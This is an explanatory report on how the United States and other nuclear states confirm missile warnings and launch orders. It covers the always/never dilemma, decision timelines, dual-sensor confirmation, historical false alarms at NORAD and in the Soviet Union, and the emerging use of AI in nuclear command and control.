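# Verifying nuclear and other strategic escalation decisions: several people, several channels, and the effect of AI

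## What has to be verified, and how little time there is

The United States and Russia keep part of their nuclear arsenals ready to fire within minutes, and they have procedures intended to keep anyone from firing a weapon by mistake. Similar caution applies to other strategic escalation decisions that fall short of nuclear use but bring it closer, such as raising alert levels or attacking another country's missile-warning satellites. Before a state makes any of these decisions, several people and several separate sources of information should confirm the grounds for it, so that one broken sensor or one confused officer cannot start a war.

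A country's nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures and equipment that carry warnings up to a leader and orders down to the weapons. Most public knowledge of such systems concerns the United States. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces the American network back to a line of Arctic radar stations begun in 1955 and describes how it grew programme by programme into a patchwork. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. These systems connect the president, who alone can order nuclear use, with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers.

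### Three questions

Three things have to be verified: that the attack is real, that the response is the right decision, and that the order is genuine. Sensors, analysts and conference calls between command centres are the check on the attack, the leader and any advisers on the line are the check on the response, and codes and launch crews are the check on the order. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, divides the process in the same way: situation assessment, then the development and evaluation of courses of action, then direction of the force. It adds that in a real decision a leader would go back and forth between the facts and the options, because each new fact changes which options make sense.

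Answering one question correctly doesn't answer the others. An authentic order can rest on a false warning. The response to a real attack can be wrong, for example if the president means a strike as a limited signal but it kills far more civilians than anyone expected. And crews can receive a launch order that nobody gave. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019), a former Minuteman launch officer, mentions an exercise in which US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of the nuclear forces, mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

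A channel is a path by which evidence or an order reaches a decision-maker, with its own source, equipment and people. An infrared satellite with its ground station and analysts is one channel, and a radar in Greenland with its own crew is another. A single-point error is one fault, mistake or malicious act that can by itself cause a wrong decision. In 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show a Soviet attack that was not happening. Officers recognised the alarm as false before the president had to make a decision, so the fault was not a single-point error. It could have been one if the displays had been the only channel.

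The chip produced a false positive, a warning of an attack that is not happening. A false negative is a failure to report a real attack. Crews can make the same two kinds of error with orders, by accepting a forged one or rejecting a genuine one. Decisions can also go wrong in both ways. Chambers and colleagues worry that a president might strike on bad information, or might lack the confidence to strike in time to prevent further attacks. They consider a massive launch against no threat at all extremely unlikely, and see a greater danger that leaders in an actual war will misread what the enemy has done or intends.

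### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver named the underlying problem the "always/never" dilemma. In *Pressing the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) explain that nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never without such an order. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, applies the same words to the warhead, which must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never in any other circumstances.

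The two demands conflict because each added check on warnings and orders stops some true ones as well as some false ones. Most nuclear states have some version of a two-person rule, which requires a second officer to agree before a launch. This keeps a rogue officer from launching alone, but the second officer may be dead, cut off or unconvinced when the order is genuine. Checks also take time, and an order that arrives too late fails as surely as one that never arrives. Removing checks makes retaliation more certain but increases the risk of a launch that no proper authority wanted. For example, a government that fears losing its leadership in a surprise attack can let military commanders launch on their own authority or, in the extreme case, build a "dead hand" that fires after the leaders are dead.

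Some safety measures avoid the tradeoff between safety and military performance. Chambers and colleagues give the example of warheads designed so that an accidental explosion starting at one point will not produce a nuclear yield, which they credit with fewer accidents and better military performance. A gate in the path of a warning or an order cannot avoid the tradeoff, because its whole function is to stop things.

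The United States puts numbers on both sides of the dilemma, but they don't cover whether the warning behind a launch order is true. On the "never" side, the Department of Defense requires that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident. On the "always" side, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 Strategic Command instruction released under freedom-of-information law. The instruction requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and do everything necessary to commit a weapon within the time limit. The services choose the method of calculation, and Strategic Command approves it. The instruction also grades the radio links from airborne launch-control aircraft to the missile fields, rating 99 per cent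 connectivity as satisfactory and anything below 96 per cent as unacceptable. Hayes points out that the calculation of whether a warhead will reach its target assumes a valid, correctly issued order. If the right person ordered a launch through the right channels because of a false warning, it would count as a success on the "always" side and would not violate the limits on the "never" side.

### The minutes available

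According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine closer to shore might take half that. If the president wants to launch the silo-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, the military has to detect and assess the attack and brief the president, who has to decide, and then the order has to be transmitted and the missiles launched, all within that flight time. Blair reconstructs the timeline for a Russian land-based attack as follows.

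| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's hot plume and sends the data to several command centres |
| By 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a nuclear threat to North America |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
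| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates; ground radars detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15 |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president names an option and proves their identity with a code |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon's war room formats and transmits the order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews authenticate the order, unlock the selected missiles and send the launch signals |
| 22 to 27 | ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |

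The president gets about seven of the thirty minutes, but may have less time to decide after the attack is confirmed. The American system relies on dual phenomenology, the confirmation of an attack by two types of sensor that rest on different physics, and the radar confirmation may not arrive until minute 15. The president would then have two minutes left. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis's illustrated timeline for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives a similar estimate of two to three minutes at best to weigh the options.

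Blair's sequence leaves no time for deliberation if a submarine fires a missile from near the coast. Ten minutes pass before deliberation starts and about five more between the president's choice and the first ICBM leaving its silo, which together equal the missile's whole flight time. Crews and staffs could presumably hurry some steps or run them in parallel, but this would save little time. Blair also expects that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected. Cortino and Murphy expect hypersonic glide missiles, which manoeuvre at very high speed, to cut decision time further.

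Few of these figures are official. The flight times come from a research office of Congress, which attributes the figure of "less than 10 minutes" for the president's decision to some analysts. Chambers and colleagues reviewed Pentagon documents, interviewed retired heads of Strategic Command and wrote a classified annex, but in public they refer only to "a limited number of minutes". The step-by-step timings come from Blair and Lewis, and declassified documents partly support them. The National Security Archive (2019), a private collection of released government documents, published a 1975 report by the RAND research organisation that put Minuteman missiles at high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. This is consistent with Blair's interval of five to ten minutes between decision and launch. Before there were early-warning satellites, radar alone gave roughly fifteen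 minutes' notice, according to the same archive. NTI separately estimates that launching takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine-based ones, which leaves between 18 and 28 minutes for everything that comes before.

Analysts disagree about how quickly a president would have to decide. The silo missiles don't have to be launched before they are hit, because American submarines on patrol would survive an attack and the president could wait, gather more information and retaliate later. Chambers and colleagues stress that successive administrations have chosen not to depend on launching on warning. They also think a quick nuclear decision would most likely follow an enemy's use of a nuclear weapon in a regional war, where the pressure would build over hours or days. Critics reply that as long as the option to launch promptly exists, a president may use it on a false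 alarm, and that removing it would force the president to wait for better evidence. The option's defenders, as the Congressional Research Service summarises them, doubt that any president would read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. They argue that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence because the president can choose the response that fits.

The dispute is about whether a president who could wait would feel able to. Chambers and colleagues concede that a president who feared being killed or losing contact with the forces might not. The table therefore describes the hardest case for verification rather than the typical one.

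### People and software in the process

Because there is so little time, machines already do part of the work, and governments now describe the human role in terms of a "loop". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces the usual definition to the Pentagon in 2012. A human is in the loop if the system cannot engage a target until a person has selected and authorised it. A human is on the loop if they can stop an automated action but the system does not need their input to act. A human is out of the loop if the system acts entirely by itself.

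These definitions, which nuclear-armed states loosely follow in their pledges on human control, cover who sets off the action but not what that person knows. A president who personally authorises a launch counts as in the loop even if software has already filtered the sensor data, scored the threat and ranked the options.

The software can be of several kinds. Rule-based software follows instructions that programmers wrote, for instance to raise an alert when a heat signature exceeds a set level, and an engineer with the code can trace why it did so. A trained classifier learns statistical patterns from thousands of labelled images, say of missile launchers and ordinary trucks, and uses them to label new images, usually with a confidence score. It may do badly on anything unlike its examples. A language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text to produce plausible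 continuations. It can summarise reports or draft options, but its mistakes can be as fluent as its correct answers.

Rule-based software is the kind of AI with a documented use inside NC3. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes warning systems that raise and escalate alerts at preset thresholds, and programs that compose a launch message once a human has decided. Classifiers are used in the neighbouring field of military intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) cites the image-recognition models of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, once led. Shanahan also reports that language models were being tested across US federal agencies in 2025, and Saltini and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic were working with American nuclear weapons laboratories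 on research and risk evaluation. Other reports do not specify the type of AI. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that AI was entering NC3 cybersecurity and that the Pentagon had used it for intelligence analysis and planning in operations in Iran. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* described a search for a single AI interface to Minuteman maintenance data held in some 60 systems.

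Specialists disagree about how far AI has been integrated into NC3. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI is already under way. Shanahan, writing two months later, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. The public record is closer to Shanahan's view, because Saltini and colleagues rely on Strategic Command's stated plans and the laboratory partnerships, neither of which puts a trained model inside a warning or launch system. But Shanahan still thinks AI is almost certain to influence NC3 indirectly, through neighbouring intelligence and planning systems.

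AI's attraction is mostly speed. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information, and General Anthony Cotton, who then headed Strategic Command, said that it would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Admiral Richard Correll, the current commander, warned in a speech covered by Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* that AI could also help adversaries speed up cyberattacks and targeting in ways that leave less time to decide. Shanahan worries that the people at the end of the process may not know that AI has shaped the information in front of them and, in a real crisis, may have no time to ask.

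## How a missile warning is confirmed

After an American infrared satellite reports a hot plume, the military has to establish whether the heat came from a missile, where the missile is going, and whether to alert the president. Strategic Instruction 534-16, a 111-page document that Strategic Command issued in September 2011, sets out much of the procedure for missile warning and for detecting nuclear explosions. Strategic Command released a censored copy to the Nautilus Institute, a research group, in 2018, and Hayes (2026) explains it point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*. A newer instruction may have replaced the 2011 one, and the computers and communication links have probably changed, but Hayes considers the basic design as relevant now as in 2011.

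### Detection, discrimination and notification

The instruction divides warning into three tasks. Detection means distinguishing a launch or nuclear explosion from satellites already in orbit and from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means using the event's direction and location to judge whether it threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means sending the results to command centres by computer or voice. Operators can adjust the threshold for reporting at each stage, but the instruction states that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

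The satellite's signal travels through a relay station to the Mission Control Station at Buckley in Colorado, which the 2nd Space Warning Squadron operates. Computers there combine the readings into an event report. A backup site can run and release data at the same time, but only one site is in charge. Each report goes out along two routes, a fast one for peacetime and a slower one that should survive an attack, and software at the receiving end deletes the second copy. Without that software, one missile could look like two, or one report could be mistaken for two independent ones.

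The reports go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command with a command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, describes how NORAD checked them in the 1980s. The Missile Warning Center phoned the sensor sites to ask whether their displays showed the same launch. The Space Center compared the object with more than 4,000 known objects in space, the Solar Center reported any solar activity, and the Intelligence Center added relevant information, such as that a test was due. These checks identify ordinary explanations for a strange signal, and staff can start them before a second sensor detects anything.

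Judging whether a launch is a threat is harder than detecting it, because in the first minutes of flight nobody can say exactly where a missile will land. Computers project a "fan", the area the missile could reach. On the night of 14 March 1980, NORAD detected launches from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, where Soviet tests were common. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, a memo to the national security adviser, that one missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had detected real missiles, and only their destination was in doubt.

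Under the instruction, a missile counts as a threat if it could endanger North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, American forces or interests, or allies. Planned American and Canadian launches have their own category so that they don't set off the same process.

### Why satellites and radars check each other

An infrared satellite detects a missile only while its motor is burning. Hart and Goldwater (1980), two US senators, explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* that the system compares the heat pattern with those recorded from earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can produce similar patterns, including sunlight reflecting off a surface and, according to Hayes, the afterburners of jet aircraft. Less sensitive satellites would raise fewer false alarms but might miss a launch.

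Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo from a solid object, which gives the object's position and speed. Computers use these to calculate where it came from and where it will land. Glare and heat don't affect this measurement, but radar also detects solid objects that aren't missiles. In 1960 a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, according to the National Security Archive. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon registered a spent rocket body, about to fall out of orbit, as a missile from a submarine.

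The two types of sensor therefore tend to make different mistakes. Sunlit cloud doesn't return a radar echo that moves along a missile's path, and a falling rocket body has no burning motor at the launch point the radar calculates. A real ballistic missile should produce both signals, in the right order and with matching positions. This is why the United States uses dual phenomenology. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), the directive on the warning units' missions, states that the infrared satellites cannot provide unambiguous strategic warning alone. It lists seven ground radars and describes them as a system "separate and distinct" from the satellites.

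Dual phenomenology can show that a missile is in flight and roughly where it is heading, but not why someone fired it or what it carries. Both types of sensor will correctly detect a test, a conventional strike or a missile aimed at a third country. RAND gives two examples of developments that could lead both satellites and radars to detect what looks like an attack: the spread of ballistic missiles to more countries, and American conventional weapons mounted on converted ICBMs. Dual phenomenology also doesn't protect against errors that arise after the data from both sensors enter the same computer. In 1980, the faulty chip caused false reports of missiles that neither satellites nor radars had detected. Hayes also doubts that a warning system built around ballistic missiles can track cruise missiles and drones well enough to give early warning of them.

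Two satellites watching the same area provide what the instruction calls "stereo" coverage. One satellite can measure the direction of a hot spot but not its distance, whereas two at different angles can locate it in three dimensions and track its path. Stereo coverage should also help identify reflections, since glare that reaches one satellite may miss the other. It is not dual phenomenology, because both satellites measure heat and would both detect a large fire.

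The instruction grades coverage by colour so that commanders know how far to trust a report, or the absence of one. For warning of attacks on the United States, it grades each type of sensor by how much of the threat area it covers: green for 75 per cent or more, yellow for 25 to 74.9 per cent, and red for less than 25 per cent. An overall rating for dual coverage draws on the satellite and radar grades. A green grade can still leave gaps. If satellites and radars each covered 75 per cent of the same area, their coverage might overlap in only half of it, and only one type of sensor could detect a launch from the other half. The rules for regional warning are stricter about satellites, grading an area green only if all of it has stereo coverage. Regional units must also immediately report any change in their status that lasts, or that they expect to last, more than two minutes.

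Confirmation takes time because a missile has to rise above the radar's horizon before the radar can detect it. Marsh estimated that radar detection would come 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch, earlier than Blair's estimate of 10 to 15 minutes for a Russian land-based attack. A missile on a low, flat trajectory stays below the horizon for longer. Marsh calculated that after confirmation of an ICBM attack, the president would still have 14 to 21 minutes to order a launch, depending on when the radar detected the missile and whether the launch took three minutes or six. For a submarine missile with a 12-minute flight, confirmation at 5.5 minutes would leave only 3.5 minutes to order a launch, even if the launch took just three minutes. Confirmation at 9.5 minutes would come too late. Marsh concluded that a president facing a submarine attack might have to decide using evidence from one type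 of sensor.

### Warning the president and warning troops

The instruction distinguishes strategic warning, for national leaders, from theatre warning, for soldiers in a war zone. Strategic warning supports decisions about nuclear forces. The instruction requires it to be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous, with "little room for error". Theatre warning tells forces in a region that a missile may be heading for them and estimates where and when it will land. Short-range missiles arrive so quickly that regional commanders have adopted a policy of "assured" warning, under which they give priority to the fastest report and accept more false ones.

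Both policies make sense given the consequences of a mistake. Troops lose a few minutes if they run to a shelter for a false alarm, but they may die if a correct warning comes too late. A false strategic warning could contribute to a nuclear launch.

Strategic and theatre missile warnings both start with the same satellites and the same ground station at Buckley. The station sends strategic data over one network and theatre data over another, and someone has to identify the type of missile correctly because the label prompts different actions further up the chain of command. Hayes worries that a regional incident could now escalate within minutes through a centrally run global warning system. By Hayes's account, loosely connected regional commands would have absorbed many such errors in the 1980s. Hayes infers this danger from the system's design and does not cite an incident in which it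 happened.

The number of missiles has also grown. Hayes reports that a quiet shift at Buckley deals with six to 20 missiles, while wars such as those in Ukraine and Iran can produce hundreds in a day. Hayes also objects to the word "unambiguous", which the instruction repeats many times. Information in a real crisis is usually incomplete or degraded, and procedures that assume otherwise may mislead the people who follow them.

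### Rules for the people who report

In peacetime, an operator at a theatre warning unit must take two separate actions to send a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. The instruction calls this two-action release, and it is meant to prevent accidental reports. The same operator performs both actions, so it isn't a two-person rule and wouldn't stop an operator who mistakenly believes a report is correct. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce the requirement to a single action. This saves perhaps a second or two, but it removes the safeguard when operators are under the most pressure and an accidental report could do the most harm.

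The unit that detects a launch also reports it by voice on a conference call. The operator follows a script, first identifying the unit and telling everyone to stand by for a launch report. The operator then says whether there has been one launch or several, from which country, and, where regional rules require it, which areas are at risk. In a drill, the operator first says "exercise" three times. The script makes a tired or frightened operator less likely to leave something out and helps listeners notice if they have missed part of the message.

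The reporting unit or the Missile Warning Center then polls the participants one by one. If someone doesn't answer, the caller says "Nothing Heard", moves on, and normally tries to reach the missing participant on a separate line. Under the instruction, staff should expect some users to be silent during real events, since they may be busy with the missile. The Missile Warning Center then gives a summary that includes the worst case and identifies any information it knows to be false, and polls the most important regional sites again. If the Center cannot join the call, the unit that first reported the launch runs the conference and gives the summary.

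The instruction also plans for specific mistakes:

| Error | What it means | What the unit does |
|---|---|---|
| False report | A unit released a report of an event that did not happen or did not meet the reporting criteria | Sends a cancellation message and reconvenes the call to announce it |
| Mission failure | An operator failed to release a report of a missile that met the criteria | Cannot recall anything; the instruction counts it as a failure of the mission |
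| Double release | A unit reported one missile under two track numbers | Cancels one message and reports the valid missile by voice |
| Mistyping | The final report gave the wrong type of missile | Sends updated data if it has any, reconvenes the call and explains the cause in a daily report |

If a fault in the system keeps producing false reports, the unit can switch off its transmission equipment until the fault is fixed. This keeps the false data from reaching others, but the unit cannot report a real launch while the equipment is off. If the data lines or the computers in Cheyenne Mountain fail, staff at the sensor sites read out their information over the phone in a set format.

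Who judges what a report means depends on where the attack is. The head of NORAD assesses attacks on North America, regional commanders assess attacks on forces and allies in their areas, and the head of Strategic Command assesses attacks on American spacecraft. Strategic Command also takes over if the responsible command cannot do its job. The commander must assess each nuclear explosion separately, even after judging an earlier missile or explosion to be part of an attack.

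The drawback of this backup arrangement is that one headquarters would both judge the attack and recommend the response if Strategic Command had to take over the assessment from NORAD. Hart and Goldwater recommended that one command decide whether the country is under attack and another manage the response, because the two tasks would come at a moment of extreme tension and involve different considerations. They found nobody who disagreed, but also almost no formal study of the question.

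### The ladder of conferences

Evidence of a possible attack on North America passes through a series of conference calls, each including more senior people than the last. The best public descriptions date from the 1980s, when four command posts took part: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (which ran the bombers and land-based missiles), the Pentagon's war room and its alternate in Maryland. Submarine-launched missiles leave so little time that the satellites and some radars sent data about them directly to all four posts. NORAD also sent out its own analysis, so duty officers could compare it with the data they had received. Data from the other sensors went only to NORAD, and the other posts received only its results.

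A duty officer at any of the four posts could call a missile display conference, the lowest step. Participants checked the signal with the sensor sites, and the head of NORAD ended the conference by judging whether there was a threat. If there might be one, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They could also order measures to protect the forces, such as preparing bombers for takeoff. The last step was a missile attack conference with the president. By 1985 nobody had called one for a real event. President Carter took part in a simulated one in October 1977, which the National Security Archive (2024) describes as the first such exercise to involve a president.

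NORAD's commander also had to state how much confidence to place in the warning. In Marsh's account, confidence was high if more than one family of sensors had confirmed the threat, and low if the evidence came from only one. Blair's more recent timeline has three levels. Marsh expected the commander to call a threat assessment conference even on a low-confidence warning, without waiting for the radars, because waiting would leave the president less time to decide. Marsh also expected any president to be reluctant to retaliate on low confidence, but described no rule against it.

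Saltini and colleagues describe a stricter system, in which an American alert requires detection by at least two independent types of sensor, known as dual phenomenology. This fits the older evidence only if "alert" means something close to a high-confidence warning. In the 1980s one type of sensor was enough to start a conference, and in June 1980 bomber crews started their engines because of a computer display that no sensor data supported. Dual phenomenology is better understood as a condition for high confidence than as a requirement for any reaction at all.

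Marsh obtained the following counts from NORAD.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences to evaluate a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

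The routine conferences dealt with events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and with changes to the sensors that might produce odd readings. Of the 999 conferences about a possible threat, six led to a threat assessment conference. The duty officers and staff at the sensor sites settled the rest.

The number of possible threats rose almost sixfold in these years, which alarmed some outside researchers. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling conferences. If so, the figures are weak evidence about whether the system was becoming less reliable. The fall to zero in the last column is also hard to interpret, because NORAD both corrected the faults behind the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and changed its procedure. After the change, if a sensor site did not confirm what NORAD's displays showed, NORAD would probably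 look for a fault in its own equipment before bringing in senior officers.

The Senate report contradicts Marsh on at least two of the six threat assessment conferences, all of which Marsh treats as false alarms in which the sensor site had no sign of a launch. In October 1979 the Oregon radar itself produced the false report, and in March 1980 the Soviet missiles were real. Officers did not always believe in the threat when they called a threat assessment conference. In June 1980 the Pentagon's duty officer called one partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The counts show that most odd signals stopped at the lowest step, but not how the same people would have handled a real attack, or a false alarm that both satellites and radars supported. Hayes points out that no comparable figures are public for the present day.

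### Russia and China

Outsiders know much less about how Russia confirms an attack than about how the United States does, and Hayes hopes that other nuclear states will begin to publish their warning procedures. Russia also has satellites and radars, so it can in principle compare two types of evidence. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) used public information about both countries' warning systems to model how either might misread a false alarm. Marsh, an American officer writing during the Cold War, thought that the Soviet Union had designed its missile forces for quick launch but found it unimaginable that the Soviets would keep them ready to launch on warning in peacetime. This reading of Soviet doctrine and statements doesn't establish what a Soviet warning officer had to confirm.

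In a crisis, both countries have had reason to treat the loss of a sensor as a possible sign of attack, since an enemy might blind the warning system before striking. Russian military doctrine has allowed leaders to consider a first strike if someone attacks key parts of the warning or command system. An ordinary sensor failure could then remove one of the channels that might expose a false alarm, and also look like evidence that the alarm was true.

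In a hypothetical case from RAND, low oil and gas prices leave Russia short of money to maintain its warning system. One of its northern radars starts to fail reliability tests, and a month later its satellites have trouble too. Radars and satellites work on different physical principles, but the same shortage of money weakens both.

China is building a system that could launch a counterstrike before incoming warheads explode. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, cite the Pentagon's 2025 assessment that China has several large radars and infrared satellites for this purpose. China therefore has the equipment for dual phenomenology. It is not known whether its procedures require two separate confirmations, but Richter and Tom think they probably do not.

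Their main argument concerns sensor fusion, the combining of data from several sensors into one picture or one confidence score. Researchers connected with the Chinese military have published methods for using it to recognise ballistic missiles faster. A fused score can hide where the confidence came from. Suppose a satellite reading makes an attack 1,000 times more likely relative to a false alarm, while the radar reading adds nothing. Software that multiplies the two would give about the same score if each reading made an attack 32 times more likely. Only the second case contains two confirmations, and an officer who has only the combined score cannot tell which case it is.

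Some Chinese analysts disagree and expect AI to improve the quality of the data, help officers distinguish real attacks from false ones and leave more time for a decision. Fusing data from several sensors can reduce the effect of noise in any one of them and keep the system working if one fails. In the American system, the computers at Buckley fuse satellite data before they send out a report. But dual phenomenology depends on officers still being able to look at the satellite and radar evidence separately. The Strategic Air Command learned the importance of separate evidence in June 1980, when its staff could compare NORAD's processed display with data directly from the sensors.

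Richter and Tom also point to signs that China values speed over protection against false alarms. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the main worry was missing a real attack. More recently, a Chinese military university publication praised a missile-force researcher for removing security measures that slowed down command procedures. However, a 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper cited false alarms from 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated retaliation.

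Most of this evidence comes from research papers and public commentary, which may not reflect what warning crews do. Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusing data doesn't rule out a requirement for two confirmations, and that outsiders can't judge the matter with high confidence. They would change their assessment if evidence showed that Chinese officers use fused scores only as advice, or that separate programs assess the satellite and radar data before anyone combines them.

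## False alarms and the checks that caught them

Much of the public evidence of how people have checked mistaken warnings comes from five false alarms. Two occurred at NORAD, in November 1979 and June 1980. Soviet satellites produced another in September 1983, a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russian radar crews in January 1995, and an emergency agency in Hawaii told the public in January 2018 that a missile was coming. Officials and investigators left detailed records of the American cases, but much of what outsiders know about the Soviet and Russian ones comes from later recollections.

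### Test data at NORAD, November 1979

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack that NORAD was using to test its new computers appeared on its live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives a similar account. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) rejects this account and describes the transfer of test data to the live display as unexplained. In a March 1980 letter released by the Archive, NORAD's commander wrote that months of testing had failed to reproduce the fault. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

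The system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos, gives the official account. The longest memo is from Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, to President Carter. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false, so they began alerting and verification procedures, and the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, but the president was not aboard.

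The direct line from the sensors to the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon exposed the error. Within 60 seconds, officers there noticed that the sensor readings were inconsistent with a real mass attack. The infrared satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and showed no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. The conference dismissed the attack in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting up to NORAD's formal assessment that no attack was under way.

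Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter in a memo that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. The memo is the better evidence because Brown had the military's reports and wrote it within two weeks of the event, although he had a reason to reassure the president.

NORAD officers had seen the danger of testing on the live system and had asked for a separate test computer, but their superiors refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force paid $16 million for a separate test site, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditing agency, the GAO.

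### A failed chip, June 1980

The false data of June 1980 came from messages that NORAD sent constantly to check its lines to the other command posts. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in the device that assembled them began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so different posts received different numbers.

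At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, then more eighteen seconds later. Staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch and no display showing what it was sending to others. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that within the first two minutes bomber crews received the order to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed ICBMs, and later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

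Hart and Goldwater found that officers dismissed the data because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the information differed between command posts. Brown estimated that it took two to three minutes to recognize the false alarm. The Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

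Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and false warnings again reached the other command posts. Bomber crews started their engines a second time. GAO lists this as another threat assessment conference, but a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), says the incident did not reach that level. Marsh's count of two such conferences in 1980 agrees with the memo.

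NORAD then changed the format of the line checks, installed a display of its outgoing messages and added software to compare each message with the data behind it. The command posts also kept voice lines permanently open, according to the National Security Archive. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. In July, Brown reported that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark in the margin. The chip is still the most likely cause, but this has not been proven.

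The best-known story from these alarms rests on one person's memory. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told a colleague, Robert Gates, that he got a 3 a.m. call from his military assistant, William Odom, reporting some 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. A third cancelled the alarm one minute before Brzezinski intended to call the president. The Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, and Kimball dates them to June 1980. June fits better because that alarm came in the middle of the night and a chip that wrote 2s over zeros could have produced 2,200. But the chip could not have produced 250, and three calls are hard to fit into the two or three minutes that Brown reported.

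### The Soviet satellite alarm, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the satellite system reported the launch of an American Minuteman missile, and then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the period as very tense, with the United States about to deploy new missiles in Europe. Petrov judged the alarm false and reported it as such. Later accounts usually attribute the signals to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

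According to Physics Today, Petrov later said he judged the alarm false mainly because the United States would have opened a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. But missiles launched from the United States would have taken several minutes to come within range of Soviet radars, so a clear radar screen meant little at first. If Petrov decided early, he must have relied on the small number of missiles and his distrust of the satellites, with the radars confirming his decision afterwards.

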